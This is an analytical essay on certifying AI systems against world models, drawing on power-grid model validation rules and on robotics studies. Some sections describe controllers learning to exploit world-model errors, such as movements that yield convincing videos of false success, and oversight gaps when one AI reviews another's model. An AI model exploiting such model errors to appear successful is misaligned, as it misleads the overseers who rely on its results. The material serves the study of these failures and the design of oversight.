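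$$\delta h^2$$

points in each direction. The limit grows with the square of the horizon, so planning ten times as far ahead raises it a hundredfold. With $\delta$ at 1.1 in a million and a horizon of 8,760 steps, it comes to about 88 points out of a possible 8,760, or the same 1 percent as before. The worst-case arithmetic thus survives optimisation, provided that $\delta$ really is the largest error anywhere and not an average.

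Dalrymple and colleagues guard against this pressure in their definition of a safety specification, which must be something a system can satisfy completely. A goal such as "as much damping as possible" does not qualify. Once damping reaches the required 3 percent, the system gains nothing by looking for actions that make it appear higher. But the system will usually be maximising something else, such as profit, and that will push it towards plans that only just meet the specification. On those plans, even a small model error is enough to cause a violation.

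### Robots that practise in a generated video

Robotics researchers have met this problem in practice, because robots learn by trial and error and real trials are slow and expensive. In *WoVR* (2026), Jiang, Zhou and colleagues trained a robot controller that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The controller practised in a world model that generates video of what the camera would show, while a small classifier judged from the video whether the robot succeeded. They then tested it on LIBERO, a set of tasks in a conventional physics simulator, which stood in for the real world.

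Their curves show that when the video model stayed fixed, the controller's success inside it could keep rising while its success on LIBERO lagged behind. The video sometimes showed the gripper picking up an object it had missed. Practice then rewarded the controller for movements that produced a convincing video of success.

The flawed model was still useful. On two groups of tasks, the controller's success rate rose from 50.0 percent to 75.8 percent after it practised in a model trained on 1,500 recordings of its own earlier attempts. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the original controller raised this only to 77.5 percent. When Jiang and colleagues instead recorded the additional 1,000 attempts after a first round of practice, the rate reached 82.5 percent. The improved controller made movements that the original had rarely tried, and the model needed data on them.

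Video models may also overstate success before any optimisation begins. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared the outcomes in generated videos with the correct outcomes for four controllers on three two-armed tasks. For its baseline models, the share of successes in the videos was roughly $0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true share. A controller that succeeds 90 percent of the time would be rated about right, but one that succeeds 10 percent of the time would appear to succeed 18 percent. The rating is thus least reliable for poor controllers, which a safety check most needs to catch. *DreamTrue*'s own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

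Other results look much better. *WoVR+* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between success in a world model and success on real robots, with 120 trials of each kind for six combinations of task and controller. But the controllers had not yet trained in the model, and a model that ranks existing controllers correctly can still mislead one that trains against it. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual results differed little even though the system chose its actions by optimising within the model. It planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, so errors had little time to build up. The comparison covered only one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and this approach would help less with actions whose harm appears only later.

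### Penalties, repairs and margins

The most common remedy is to discourage a system from going where the model is unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a separate network to estimate how unrealistic each generated video clip is, on a scale $H$ from 0 to 1. They then reduced the reward $R$ for the clip to

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On three groups of LIBERO tasks, success rose from 48.7 percent for the untrained controller to 63.7 percent. Two rival methods reached 56.8 and 60.9 percent, though the better of them was a version of WoVR without its update to the world model. A strong penalty made the controller discard experience that was still useful, a weak one let it learn from fictions, and the best setting differed from task to task. The network that detects unrealistic clips is itself a learned model,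 so a controller might learn to exploit that too.

*In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops an imagined run once it no longer resembles the recorded ones. Judging the whole run predicted failures much better than judging each step separately, perhaps because a series of ordinary steps can lead to a state that no recording covers. Both remedies give up some ability to gain reliability, as does the wider range of motor shares.

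Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model instead. Their method shows people two simulated runs and asks which is more physically realistic. If asked which run is better, someone might choose one that passes through a maze wall because it reaches the goal sooner, which would reinforce the error. The method concentrates its questions where several versions of the model disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the questions were spread evenly.

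Accuracy of 97.2% per prediction is a large improvement for a maze but far from what a safety certificate needs. If the remaining errors fell at random, the chance of 24 correct predictions in a row would be $0.972^{24}$, or about one half. Errors in a grid model are also harder to spot than a robot going through a wall, because nobody can tell by looking that an oscillation is dying away too slowly. If every version of the model lacks the same part, their predictions may all agree, and the method will not trigger a query.

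A safety margin can make up for model errors that nobody has fixed. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that if a policy's cost in the model is far enough below the limit, its real cost over the same number of steps is also within the limit. The necessary margin depends on the model's average errors, so it doesn't require a worst-case error bound for every state and action. But the averages are taken over the situations this policy meets in the real world, so measuring them directly requires running the policy there, ideally in a small trial where mistakes do little harm. Averages from an earlier policy may be far too low, for the same reason that recordings of the original robot controller added so little.

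Continued measurement matters for the same reason. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found that AI agents trained only on a fixed set of recordings kept a pronounced gap between the results their models predicted and the real results, because no new experience corrected them. Checks made inside the model cannot reveal that gap. As Yu points out, meeting a cost limit within the model does not show that the model predicted the real cost correctly.

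People can exploit a model's errors too, even without meaning to. An engineer who adjusts a design until the verifier accepts it may end up with a design that passes because of a flaw in the world model. A company that can choose between two equally plausible models of its power plant has a reason to submit the one that lets it sell more power.

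## Who checks the model

In North America, the generator owner both supplies a power plant's model and tests it. The owner measures how the plant responds and sends the results to the transmission planner with the model, which the planner accepts or rejects. NERC writes the rules for this exchange and FERC approves them, after which either body can enforce them. The rules don't make either body responsible for testing plants.

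### One solar farm's model

Quint, Bauer and colleagues describe how the model of a new solar farm is usually made in *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability*. A project developer chooses the inverters and the plant controller, the computer that coordinates them, and gets a model of each from its manufacturer. A consultant usually combines these into one model of the plant. The project developer mainly wants the planner to approve the model, because the farm can't connect to the grid without an agreement.

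The model may then stop matching the plant. The consultant may change settings during the studies without telling the manufacturers. Even if the manufacturers hear of the changes, the engineers who set up the plant may not. Those engineers may also retune the controls on site. When the project developer hands the farm over to its long-term owner, it often passes on the original model.

Texas tries to prevent this with extra checks. *MOD-026-2 and ERCOT model review process* (Rose, 2026) explains that ERCOT reviews the model in detail before the plant connects. After ERCOT approves the plant for commercial operation, the owner has 30 days to send the final model and a report confirming the settings on site. Even so, some developers submit an idealised plant controller before choosing a real one, and the one they buy then fails the tests. Technicians sometimes retune a plant so heavily to pass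 its commissioning tests that ERCOT has to reject the updated model. Rose also warns owners not to rely on manufacturers to know the current settings.

NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025) is the August 2025 draft of a national standard that FERC approved the following February. It requires the owner to send the planner the model, a settings check, and a comparison of the model with the plant's measured response to a test or a real disturbance. The planner has 90 days to accept the model or reject it with an explanation. After a rejection, the owner has 90 days to send a corrected model or a technical justification for keeping the old one. If both sides use all their time and the planner takes another 90 days to review the correction, the process takes nine months. None of the draft's seven requirements names anyone to settle a remaining disagreement.

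The planner's check can also be shallow. Under the previous standard, NERC's *Reliability Standard MOD-026-1*, a model was "usable" if it started without errors, stayed steady when nothing happened, and showed positive damping after a simulated disturbance. A model that keeps a solar farm connected through every voltage dip could pass all three tests even if the real farm disconnects at the first one. The owner had to show that the model matched a recording, and the planner could object to that evidence, but the planner's own test did not include comparing the model with measurements. Under the new standard, planners write the requirements with the regional planning coordinator, so the quality of the check depends on how much they know and ask for.

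Rose lists the five most common reasons for rejecting a model in Texas: missing files, a missing template, plant data that do not match ERCOT's register, a required simulation that the owner left out, and versions of the model that behave differently in different programs. A reviewer can find all five problems without any measurements from the plant.

### Approved models with errors in them

After solar plants unexpectedly cut their output during California's Canyon 2 fire in 2017, NERC asked owners for better models. According to NERC's *Industry Webinar* (2020), many planners replied that owners had sent few models or none, and that the models they did receive were unusable or wrong. Planners said the updated models were correct, but when WECC, the western reliability council, then gave them a cursory review, it found errors.

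Planners could have found these errors themselves, since a cursory review requires no special access or equipment. Few of them followed up extensively with owners, and some who did found the owners unwilling to cooperate. California's grid operator checked more thoroughly, and by September 2019 it had accepted only six of the first 109 models it received and found problems in 95 others, according to Quint and colleagues.

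In June 2024 NERC issued a Level 2 alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, to find out how widespread the problem was. The alert recommended improvements but required only a reply. Owners of inverter-based resources had to fill in a worksheet with each plant's protection settings, control modes and model parameters. Planners and planning coordinators answered 15 questions about their own practices.

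NERC extended the deadline from September 2 to November 1 because so few owners had replied as the first date approached. NERC (2025) calls the response rate low without giving a figure, but says the extension brought in enough data to analyse. *NERC Modelling Alert and NERC Update to IBRWG* (Henry and Penney, 2025) reports that the replies covered 1,601 plants with a capacity of more than 185,000 megawatts. NERC had chosen questions it thought owners could answer from their files. But several owners depended entirely on manufacturers or consultants for the answers, and several large ones had trouble finding even basic settings of their plant controllers.

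NERC compared the settings that owners of 150 plants reported from the field with the model files those owners submitted, and with the model of the whole grid that planners share. The table gives the percentage of plants for which each pair matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's model | Field and shared grid model | Owner's model and shared grid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency at all | 87 | 87 | 84 |
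| How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| How strongly it raises output when frequency is low | 41 | 46 | 70 |
| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 42 | 35 | 68 |
| How far frequency must rise before it responds | 40 | 33 | 70 |
| Low voltage at which it enters ride-through mode | 38 | 27 | 69 |
| High voltage at which it enters ride-through mode | 52 | 37 | 66 |

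Ride-through mode is meant to keep a plant connected during a voltage disturbance. A wrong threshold changes how much current the simulated plant supplies when the voltage is abnormal. The low-voltage threshold in the shared grid model matched the reported setting at barely a quarter of the plants.

The survey is a large settings check that compares documents with other documents, so some of the errors may be in the worksheets rather than the models. Its percentages count mismatches without showing their size, and some may be too small to affect a study. On the other hand, the owners who never replied probably do not keep better records than those who did. Henry and Penney report similar results in Texas, where the models for 104 of 116 plants had the wrong value for how far frequency must move before the plant responds.

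Owners also typed their model's parameters into the worksheet by hand. For the two voltage thresholds, these entries matched the model files at 93 and 95 percent of plants, but they matched the field settings at only 35 and 44 percent. A reviewer who compared only the worksheet and the model files would have learned little about whether the model matched the plant's actual settings.

NERC's *Reliable IBR Integration and Milestone 3 of FERC Order 901* (2025), which summarises replies from 190 planners and planning coordinators, helps explain why planners approve bad models. Half required *electromagnetic transient* models, which simulate an inverter's fastest controls in detail, but only 19 percent had the tools and staff to analyse them. No more than a quarter had a numerical measure of a model's accuracy. The rest had to judge by eye, if at all, whether a simulated curve was close enough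 to a measured one.

### A strong alert with weak obligations

In May 2025 NERC moved up to a Level 3 alert, *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025), which set out four "essential actions". Transmission companies and planners should publish specific requirements for how plants must perform. Planners should ask for reports that compare each model with measurements of the actual product and match its parameters to the settings on site. They should also review the plants already operating on their grids. Plant owners should get the manufacturers' test reports, confirm that they installed what the planner studied, keep their records up to date, and watch for software updates that reset a plant's controls to factory values.

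In the alert, NERC only urged companies to do these things. Companies had to acknowledge the alert within a week and answer a set of questions by August 18, but one of the permitted answers about when they would make the changes was "No Plans to Update". NERC said it would not penalise anyone for not taking the actions. In its April report, it had already conceded that the coming alert would be voluntary, and that FERC could close the gaps more efficiently by changing the standard agreement that plants sign when they connect. *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from the regional reliability body MRO, also suggests putting the missing specifications into these agreements. The requirements would then apply before a plant connects, when its developer still needs the connection and so has a reason to produce a good model.

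NERC promised FERC an anonymised summary of the answers but does not appear to have published one. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) for February record that Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas, planned to follow up on the responses from planners and owners. They also note that no failure of inverter-based plants in Texas to ride through a disturbance reached 500 megawatts in 2025. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the models have improved, because the alert came out in the middle of that year and the size of such failures depends on which faults occur. Binding rules are now following. Texas RE tells owners that any model submitted since April 1, 2026 must meet the new standard.

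### Owners have the data and planners have the problem

MRO's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* attributes many of the modelling problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. This is unsurprising, because an accurate model costs the owner money for tests and consultants and earns it nothing once the plant is connected. If the model is wrong, the planner may approve a power flow that the grid cannot survive, and the customers of many other companies lose their supply.

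Reporting a change can even hurt the owner, because the planner may demand a new study, which is required for a "material modification" to a plant. NERC's 2020 slides include anecdotes of owners who changed their equipment without updating the model because they did not consider the change material. After the Canyon 2 fire, most solar owners said they could improve their plants' settings, but they sent few or no new models, so planners could not tell which plants had changed.

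Checking is also harder because manufacturers may want to keep their control software secret. An owner can represent a plant with a standard model, whose equations anyone can read, or with one written by the manufacturer. Henry and Penney note that planners cannot view or modify the internal parts of the manufacturer's model. Yet Quint and colleagues consider models that contain the inverter's actual control code to be among the most accurate available. So planners may have to choose between a model they can read and one that is more likely to be accurate. In the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, the manufacturer's model would be close to a black-box simulator, because planners can run it but not audit it.

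If owners submitted both kinds, the planner could check one against the other. FERC's connection rules call for both, but only 7 percent of owners submit them, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters’ Information Not Up to Date*.

NERC's new standard exempted older plants from supplying electromagnetic transient models if the manufacturer no longer supports them. When FERC considered the standard, six grid operators, including ERCOT, objected that the exemption "inappropriately shifts the burden" to planners, who have neither the knowledge nor the access to build such models. NERC replied that without the exemption, owners would have to deliberately stress their plants to learn how they respond, which would be expensive and could endanger the grid. FERC sided with NERC, on the condition that owners document the lack of support. Planners can still use a generic model with parameters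 from similar plants, but they will be doing so for the plants they know least about.

Anyone who buys an AI system with a certificate could end up in a similar position if its developer closes down or stops supporting the product. A purchase contract could require the developer to deposit the world model, its data and its test records with a third party from the start.

### Four candidates for an AI system's world model

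ARIA's original plan relied on teams of humans to audit world models, and in the 2026 thesis AI agents also help write them. Ammann also wants organisations to share proofs, so that a regulator can accept a supplier's safety case or one team can build on another's component. But sometimes the supplier will not want to reveal how its system works.

Ammann suggests drawing on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An inverter manufacturer might use one to show that its secret control code meets a public specification, according to a public model of the plant. That would remove one reason for secrecy, but someone would still have to check that the public model accurately describes the plant.

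Suppose a water company buys an AI system to run its tanks. The world model describes the tanks, pumps and sensors. The AI system's developer, the water company, an independent assessor or a regulator could validate it.

The developer is in much the same position as the inverter manufacturer. It knows its own product and may see failures at many customers' sites, which no single customer can. But it doesn't know whether a sensor has come loose in this tank, and it makes a sale when the verifier accepts the model. It should supply the model and disclose every known error in it, but it is a poor choice to make the final decision.

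The water company can fill a tank and watch what happens. It also has a stronger reason to get the model right if an overflow would flood its own pumping station than a solar farm has if its errors would damage the rest of the grid. That reason is weaker if the water would run into someone else's street. But NERC's survey showed that a company can own a plant without knowing its settings. A deployer that leaves the world model to the developer will soon be unable to check it.

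An independent assessor has no product to sell, and WECC's review shows how much an outsider can find even in a quick look. But being a separate company is not enough to make an assessor impartial. The consultant who builds a solar farm's model also comes from a separate company, but works for the client who wants it approved. An assessor whom the developer chooses and pays has a similar reason to be lenient, especially if the developer can hire a different assessor next time.

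A regulator can demand data from everyone, and NERC found many mismatches this way without visiting a plant. A regulator can also make the rejection of a model binding. But its authority covers only those the law includes. The alert after the Canyon 2 fire applied to only about half of the West's large-scale solar capacity, because the rest was in plants below a size threshold. No regulator could measure every tank either, and one that relies on the industry's reports will repeat their errors.

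Experience with the grid suggests splitting the work. The water company would take the measurements, an assessor would receive the raw recordings and decide whether the model fits them, and the regulator would suspend the certificate if the assessor objected, until the objections were resolved. The regulator should also choose the assessor, or at least prevent the developer from replacing one who rejects the model. On the grid, the planner's role is closest to the assessor's, but many planners lack the staff for it and rely on whatever comparison the owner sends.

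### Assessors inside AI companies

Some AI companies have recently let outside assessors work inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had such access at Anthropic. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has tested OpenAI's models before release. These assessors are a little like the examiners whom regulators station in banks.

This is the closest existing arrangement to an independent validator, and it handles secrecy better than the grid does. An assessor inside the company can examine material that the public never sees, while a grid planner can only run a manufacturer's model. But both arrangements are voluntary, so a company can end them by withdrawing from the agreement, which a bank cannot do with its examiner.

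These assessors also examine AI systems and how the companies handle them, not world models. An assessor with access to Anthropic's offices would learn nothing there about the sensors in a water company's tanks. To validate a world model, the assessor would need the same kind of access to the site where the AI system will operate, including permission to run tests that the site's owner would rather avoid.

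### When one AI reviews another's model

Independence becomes harder to define if one AI system writes the world model and a similar one reviews it. The two may run on different companies' computers and answer to different people but still overlook the same things.

Suppose that the writer leaves a serious error in a fraction $p$ of its models, and that a reviewer misses an ordinary error with probability $q$. Suppose also that a fraction $c$ of the writer's errors come from a blind spot that every similar AI system shares. If $k$ such reviewers examine each model, and their other mistakes are independent, the fraction of models with an undetected error is

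$$p\,\bigl(c + (1-c)\,q^k\bigr).$$

Suppose $p$ and $q$ are both 10 percent. With no shared blind spot, one reviewer leaves undetected errors in 1 percent of models, and three reviewers leave them in 0.01 percent. If half of the errors come from a shared blind spot, one reviewer leaves undetected errors in 5.5 percent of models and three still leave them in 5 percent, so adding more reviewers of the same kind achieves almost nothing.

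Measuring $c$ is hard. A company might test its reviewer by planting errors in good models and counting how many it finds. But people would plant the kinds of errors they can think of, so the test would mostly measure $q$. A better test would be to collect models in which measurements later exposed the AI writer's errors, and check whether the reviewer had approved them.

The FrodoKEM software's code and specification shared a mistake that only a test against known answers exposed. Similarly, the parameters that solar owners typed in matched their model files because both described the same mistaken idea of the plant.

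In both cases, outside evidence helped. A reviewer could therefore test the model on recordings that its writer never saw. The reviewer could also write its own model from the drawings and raw data before seeing the first one, then use both to predict the result of a new test. If the predictions differ, at least one model is wrong, but someone still has to run the test even if they agree, because both models may lack the same part. Using an AI system from another developer as the reviewer may reduce shared omissions, but two systems that learned from much the same textbooks could still have some in common.

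A human auditor does not automatically solve this. Ammann wants tools that draw an auditor's attention to unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can oversee many more AI agents. But if the AI system that wrote the model also lists the doubtful assumptions, anything it failed to think of will be missing from both the model and the list. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's gains from AI depend on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are. The auditors therefore need to choose some checks without the AI system's help, for example by picking a pump at random and timing how long it takes to fill the tank.

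## How often the model must be checked again

Timing how long a pump takes to fill a tank shows how the pump works that day. If a technician replaces the pump the following week, the result no longer applies and the test has to be repeated. Grid rules require an owner to validate a plant's model again after a fixed number of years, and a change to the plant starts a much shorter deadline.

### Ten years, or 180 days after a change

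The western utilities' rule after the 1996 blackout required models to be checked every five years. FERC's order *Generator Verification Reliability Standards* (2014) approved the national rules, MOD-026-1 for the controls that regulate a generator's voltage and MOD-027-1 for those that respond to frequency. Both gave owners ten years between validations and 180 days to report a change that altered how the plant responds.

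The new standard, MOD-026-2, merges the two earlier standards and keeps the ten-year interval. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard* (2025) explains that models "can become outdated due to various reasons over time". That justifies checking them at some regular interval, but doesn't explain why it should be ten years.

A third standard, MOD-033, applies to the whole grid model, which can be wrong even if every plant's model is right, for example because it represents the loads incorrectly. At least once every 24 months, the regional planning coordinator must compare the model with how the grid behaved in a steady state and during a local disturbance. FERC considers the latest version, MOD-033-3, an improvement because it requires the model to include inverter-based resources.

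| Standard | What it covers | Deadline | When companies must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD-026-1 and MOD-027-1 | Each plant's model | 10 years, or 180 days after a change | Until March 31, 2026 |
| MOD-026-2 | Each plant's model | 10 years, or 180 days after a change | Owners from April 1, 2029 |
| MOD-033-3 | The whole grid model | 24 months | From April 1, 2026 |
| MOD-032-2 | Data that companies supply for the grid model | Set by planning coordinators | In stages from April 1, 2028 |

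These intervals can be longer when no suitable disturbance has occurred. A planning coordinator needs a real disturbance for half of the MOD-033 comparison, and under a draft of NERC's *Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation* (2025), a coordinator that has not had one within 24 months uses the next one. The August 2025 draft of MOD-026-2 has a similar exception for generators that cannot accept a test signal. Their owners may wait until the grid's frequency moves by at least 0.04 hertz in the East or 0.08 hertz in Texas and the West, and then have another year to send the model.

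Some generators can go much longer without a test. If a plant has several identical conventional units of up to 350 megavolt-amperes each, the owner may test only one of them per decade, a different one each time. With four units, each is tested once every 40 years. The draft also exempts plants that produce less than 5 percent of their potential output from the ten-year check, though not from reporting changes. NERC reasons that there are few opportunities to test such plants. But operators may be saving such a plant for the hottest afternoons, when an error in its model would matter most.

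### Approved in 2026, binding in 2029

The new standards respond to FERC's Order No. 901 of October 2023. FERC cited 12 NERC reports on how inverter-based resources had behaved in disturbances and told NERC to write rules on data sharing, model validation, grid studies and plant performance. Plant owners would have to install disturbance recorders, and planners would have to validate the plants' models against the recordings. All of the rules must be in force by January 1, 2030, according to NERC's *Project 2020-06 Verifications of Models and Data for Generators*.

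NERC's board adopted MOD-026-2 on October 31, 2025, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2025) from IESO, which operates Ontario's grid. FERC approved it in February 2026, together with MOD-033-3 and MOD-032-2. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, lists MOD-026-2 and MOD-033-3 as effective from April 1, 2026.

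MOD-026-2, however, is effective but not yet binding. Planners have until April 1, 2027 to publish what they expect of a model, and owners have until April 1, 2029 to comply with the requirements on sending validated models and reporting changes (Coyne, *Standards Update*, 2026). According to NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025), planners need the first year to work out their process, and the two years after that still leave some time before FERC's deadline.

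But the old standards were retired just before the new one took effect, so from April 2026 to April 2029 neither appears to set a binding national deadline for reporting a change to a plant. Owners must still supply modelling data under MOD-032-1, which remains in force until 2028, and regional operators such as ERCOT have their own rules. An owner whose ten years run out during the gap also has until April 2029. A model last sent in May 2016 could by then be almost 13 years old, but few models will be that old because the ten-year requirement for voltage controls only took effect in July 2018.

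The gap comes at an awkward time. Williams reports in *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027* that regulators had made the two old standards a priority for 2026 because of the continuing risk that models of inverter-based resources do not match real behaviour. NERC's committees approved a white paper on the standards' shortcomings for such plants in March 2020, so it will have taken nine years to turn those findings into an obligation on owners.

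### When a software update counts

A solar farm's behaviour can change even when its hardware doesn't. The August 2025 draft of MOD-026-2 therefore requires the model to be checked again after changes to hardware, software, firmware (the software built into a device), control modes or settings, if they alter the plant's dynamic response. NERC held two more ballots after that draft, so the approved wording may differ.

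An update that resets a voltage threshold to its factory value would count, but one that only redraws the operator's screen would not. The owner has to tell these apart, and may not even know that an update took place. Williams warns that smaller owners in particular rely too heavily on outside firms for modelling. Under the draft, failing to identify a change is as severe a violation as reporting it more than 90 days late, and both are in the highest grade. This gives owners a reason to look for changes, but regulators can only penalise a missed change if they find it themselves.

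The draft makes that somewhat easier by requiring owners to state the firmware versions of their inverters and plant controllers. A planner could ask for the current version numbers every few months and compare them with those on file, which takes much less work than a test. But a new number doesn't show whether the plant responds differently, and a technician can retune a plant without changing the number.

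Reporting a change restarts the ten-year period only if the owner checks all of the model's parameters again, not just the ones that changed. Without this rule, an owner who adjusted one control every few years could put off the full check forever. NERC also lets planners ask for a review whenever they find a deficiency in a model, and the owner then has 180 days to respond.

### How long the model is out of date

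Suppose changes that matter arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, and that a check every $T$ years finds and repairs whatever is wrong. The probability that nothing has changed $t$ years after a check is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this over the interval gives the fraction of the time that the model is right, so the fraction of the time that it is out of date is

$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = 1 - \frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}.$$

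With one change every five years on average, $\lambda$ is 0.2 per year. A model checked every ten years is then out of date 57 percent of the time, and one checked every year is out of date 9 percent of the time.

Under the change trigger, if the owner corrects the model exactly $D$ years after each change, the model is out of date whenever a change has occurred within the last $D$ years, which has probability $1-e^{-\lambda D}$. With a deadline of 180 days, this probability is also 9 percent. The result is almost the same as for a yearly check because a yearly check finds changes that are, on average, about half a year old, but the change trigger needs far fewer checks.

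| Rule | Out of date | Average checks in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten years | 57% | 1 |
| Every five years | 37% | 2 |
| Every two years | 18% | 5 |
| Every year | 9% | 10 |
| 180 days after every change | 9% | 2 |
| 180 days after half of the changes, and every ten years | 40% | 2 |

The last row assumes that the owner overlooks half of the changes, and that each report corrects only the change it describes. The overlooked changes then remain uncorrected until the ten-year check, and most of the benefit disappears. The grid's combination of rules therefore depends heavily on owners noticing changes to their plants. The planner's review adds to the delay. If it takes the full 90 days, the 9 percent for prompt reporting becomes 14 percent.

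Even at 9 percent, a region with 100 such plants will have about nine out-of-date models at any time. If the changes are independent, the chance that all 100 models are current is less than one in 10,000. A guarantee for the whole grid would have to allow for some wrong plant models at all times, however diligent the owners are.

### What the formula ignores

The formula treats changes as independent, but they often come in clusters. If a technician changes five settings in one visit, one check can deal with all of them, so a single plant's model is out of date less often than if the changes were made separately. Clusters across plants are more dangerous. When a manufacturer sends the same update to 100 solar farms in one week, the average share of outdated models over the years may still be 9 percent, but all 100 models can be wrong at the same time.

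Many changes are harmless, and the rate should exclude them. If only one change in ten affects a safety conclusion, a plant that changes every five years has a change that matters every 50 years. With the ten-year interval, its model is then dangerously out of date only 9 percent of the time. But the check may be the only way to find out which changes are harmless.

Checks can also miss errors. If each yearly check has an even chance of missing whatever is wrong, the model is out of date 23 percent of the time instead of 9. More frequent checks would help with such misses, but not with errors the check doesn't cover. For example, according to NERC, the comparison with measurements for the standard type of plant model leaves out the functions that limit a plant's output or disconnect it. Owners only have to check the settings of those functions. Electromagnetic transient models cover large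 disturbances better, but NERC considers it infeasible to test a whole plant under such disturbances, so part of the evidence comes from factory tests of single inverters.

Such errors are probably common, since Bonneville found 60 to 70 percent of owners' models inaccurate under the western five-year rule. The formula gives figures that high only if important changes occur about every two years. More likely, many of the models had been wrong from the start, in which case a shorter interval would have repeated the same inadequate tests sooner.

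### Events that should void an AI system's certificate

Both kinds of trigger would apply to the certified AI system that the water company bought in the earlier example. Its certificate should list the events that end its validity. These events depend on what the proof assumes.

*New model weights*, the numbers a neural network learns in training, do not always void a certificate. The proof about the tank covers any controller that keeps the flow within the limit, so it would still hold if the company replaced the network but left the program that enforces the limit unchanged. New weights should void a certificate that makes a claim about the network itself. They should also void one that relies on an error rate measured with the old network, because a more capable planner may find more of the world model's errors. Changes to the system's standing instructions could have the same effect,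 much like a changed setting at a solar farm.

*New tools* added after the proof may let the AI system take actions that the world model doesn't include, and the model can't predict what those actions will do. If the company lets its AI system open a valve to a neighbouring reservoir, for example, a proof about the pumps no longer covers everything the system can do. The certificate should therefore list the permitted tools, and the system should be unable to use any others.

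*A changed environment* could mean a larger pump or a sensor in a new place. If every such change voided the certificate, it would rarely be valid, so it is better to state the range of changes it allows. For example, if the proof allows people to pour in up to $d$ litres per second, a new source of water doesn't void the certificate unless it exceeds $d$. Stating a range is also clearer than asking the owner whether a change alters the plant's "dynamic response", because anyone with a flow meter can check whether the flow is within the limit.

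*Other AI systems* can make a model wrong without any change at the company's own site. Suppose the model assumes that the other users of a shared reservoir draw water at different times. If they all buy AI systems that pump when electricity is cheapest, the water level may fall much faster than the model allows. Nobody has to tell the water company about these purchases. A new power plant needs an agreement before it connects to the grid, so the planner learns about it in advance. Operators of AI systems that share a reservoir or a market would need a similar duty to notify each other.

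*The system's own effects* are harder to list because they don't happen on a particular date. The company's AI system might offer cheaper water at night, and customers might gradually install tanks that all start filling at eleven o'clock. The model would then be out of date, because it described customers as they were before the system was introduced. No single tank purchase would seem to justify voiding the certificate, so only a scheduled check or monitoring during operation would reveal the drift.

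### An expiry date or a check after each change

AI systems may change much more often than power plants. If a relevant change occurs every month, a certificate that lasts a year is out of date 92 percent of the time. To cut this to 9 percent with scheduled checks alone, the company would have to check the model every six days.

For changes that the developer or the company controls, checking before making the change is better than using either of the grid's triggers. Owners of power plants may run a changed plant for months before the new model is due. A company could instead keep the old version of its AI system running until the verifier has approved the new one, and the certificate could name the exact weights, instructions and tools it covers. The system would then never run unchecked after a planned change. However, urgent repairs would have to wait too. If the old version has a security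 flaw, it may be safer to hand over to the backup controller until the check is finished.

FERC estimates that the administrative work for MOD-026-2 will take each generator owner 12 hours a year, at a cost of about $762. Including planners and other companies, the total is 27,312 hours and $1.7 million a year, roughly the work of 13 full-time employees for the entire country. MOD-033-3 adds only 1,952 hours. These figures cover reviewing and keeping records, but not the tests themselves, the consultants or any output lost while a plant is being tested.

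Suppose that a full check of the water company's system takes 200 hours, and that noticing and recording changes takes 12 hours a year, as FERC expects for an owner under MOD-026-2. If the system changes once every five years, checking after each change takes an average of 52 hours a year, while a yearly check takes 200 and gives about the same protection. If it changes every month, checking after each change takes 2,412 hours a year, compared with 12,000 for a check every six days. The company could reduce this to about 800 hours by combining its planned changes into four releases a year, but some improvements would arrive three months late.

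The company can save more by checking the software and the equipment separately. If only the software has changed, a computer can rerun the proof, and the measurements of the tanks and pumps remain valid. If a pump has changed, someone has to measure it. A developer with 300 identical systems at different sites can use the same software proof for all of them, but it shouldn't copy the grid's exemption for identical units, because the water companies' tanks are not identical.

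An expiry date is useful even for a company that checks every planned change. If everyone forgets to report changes, a certificate that depends on reports stays valid unless it also has an expiry date. The grid's ten-year limit is weaker than an expiry date. A late model is a violation that grows more serious with the delay, but none of the draft's seven requirements makes the plant disconnect.

A lapse can also do harm, because a town still needs water while the renewal is late. The backup controller must be able to run the pumps for as long as the renewal takes, and a regulator should stagger the expiry dates so that a shortage of assessors does not leave every water company on its backup in the same week.

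## How a mismatch between model and world is detected

When a check is due, grid engineers compare the model of a power plant with the real plant's response to a disturbance, which they either cause on purpose or wait for on the grid. For an AI system in operation, a program can compare the model with the real system continuously and raise an alarm if they differ. These methods can find an error in the model only when the real system does something that the model gets wrong.

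### Testing one plant

In a staged test, engineers change one thing at a plant and record the response. They may step the voltage setting of a generator's exciter and see how the generator's voltage follows, or disconnect a generator that is carrying load. With no power going out, the energy equation for the rotor becomes $J\omega\,\omega' = P_{\text{in}}$, so engineers can calculate the moment of inertia $J$ from how quickly the generator speeds up. They then simulate the same test and compare the simulated response with the recorded one.

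According to NERC's *Power Plant Model Verification and Testing for Synchronous Machines* (2018), the safety of staff and equipment comes first, and plant operators have the final say on which tests are reasonable. This helps explain why staged tests can miss the most extreme conditions.

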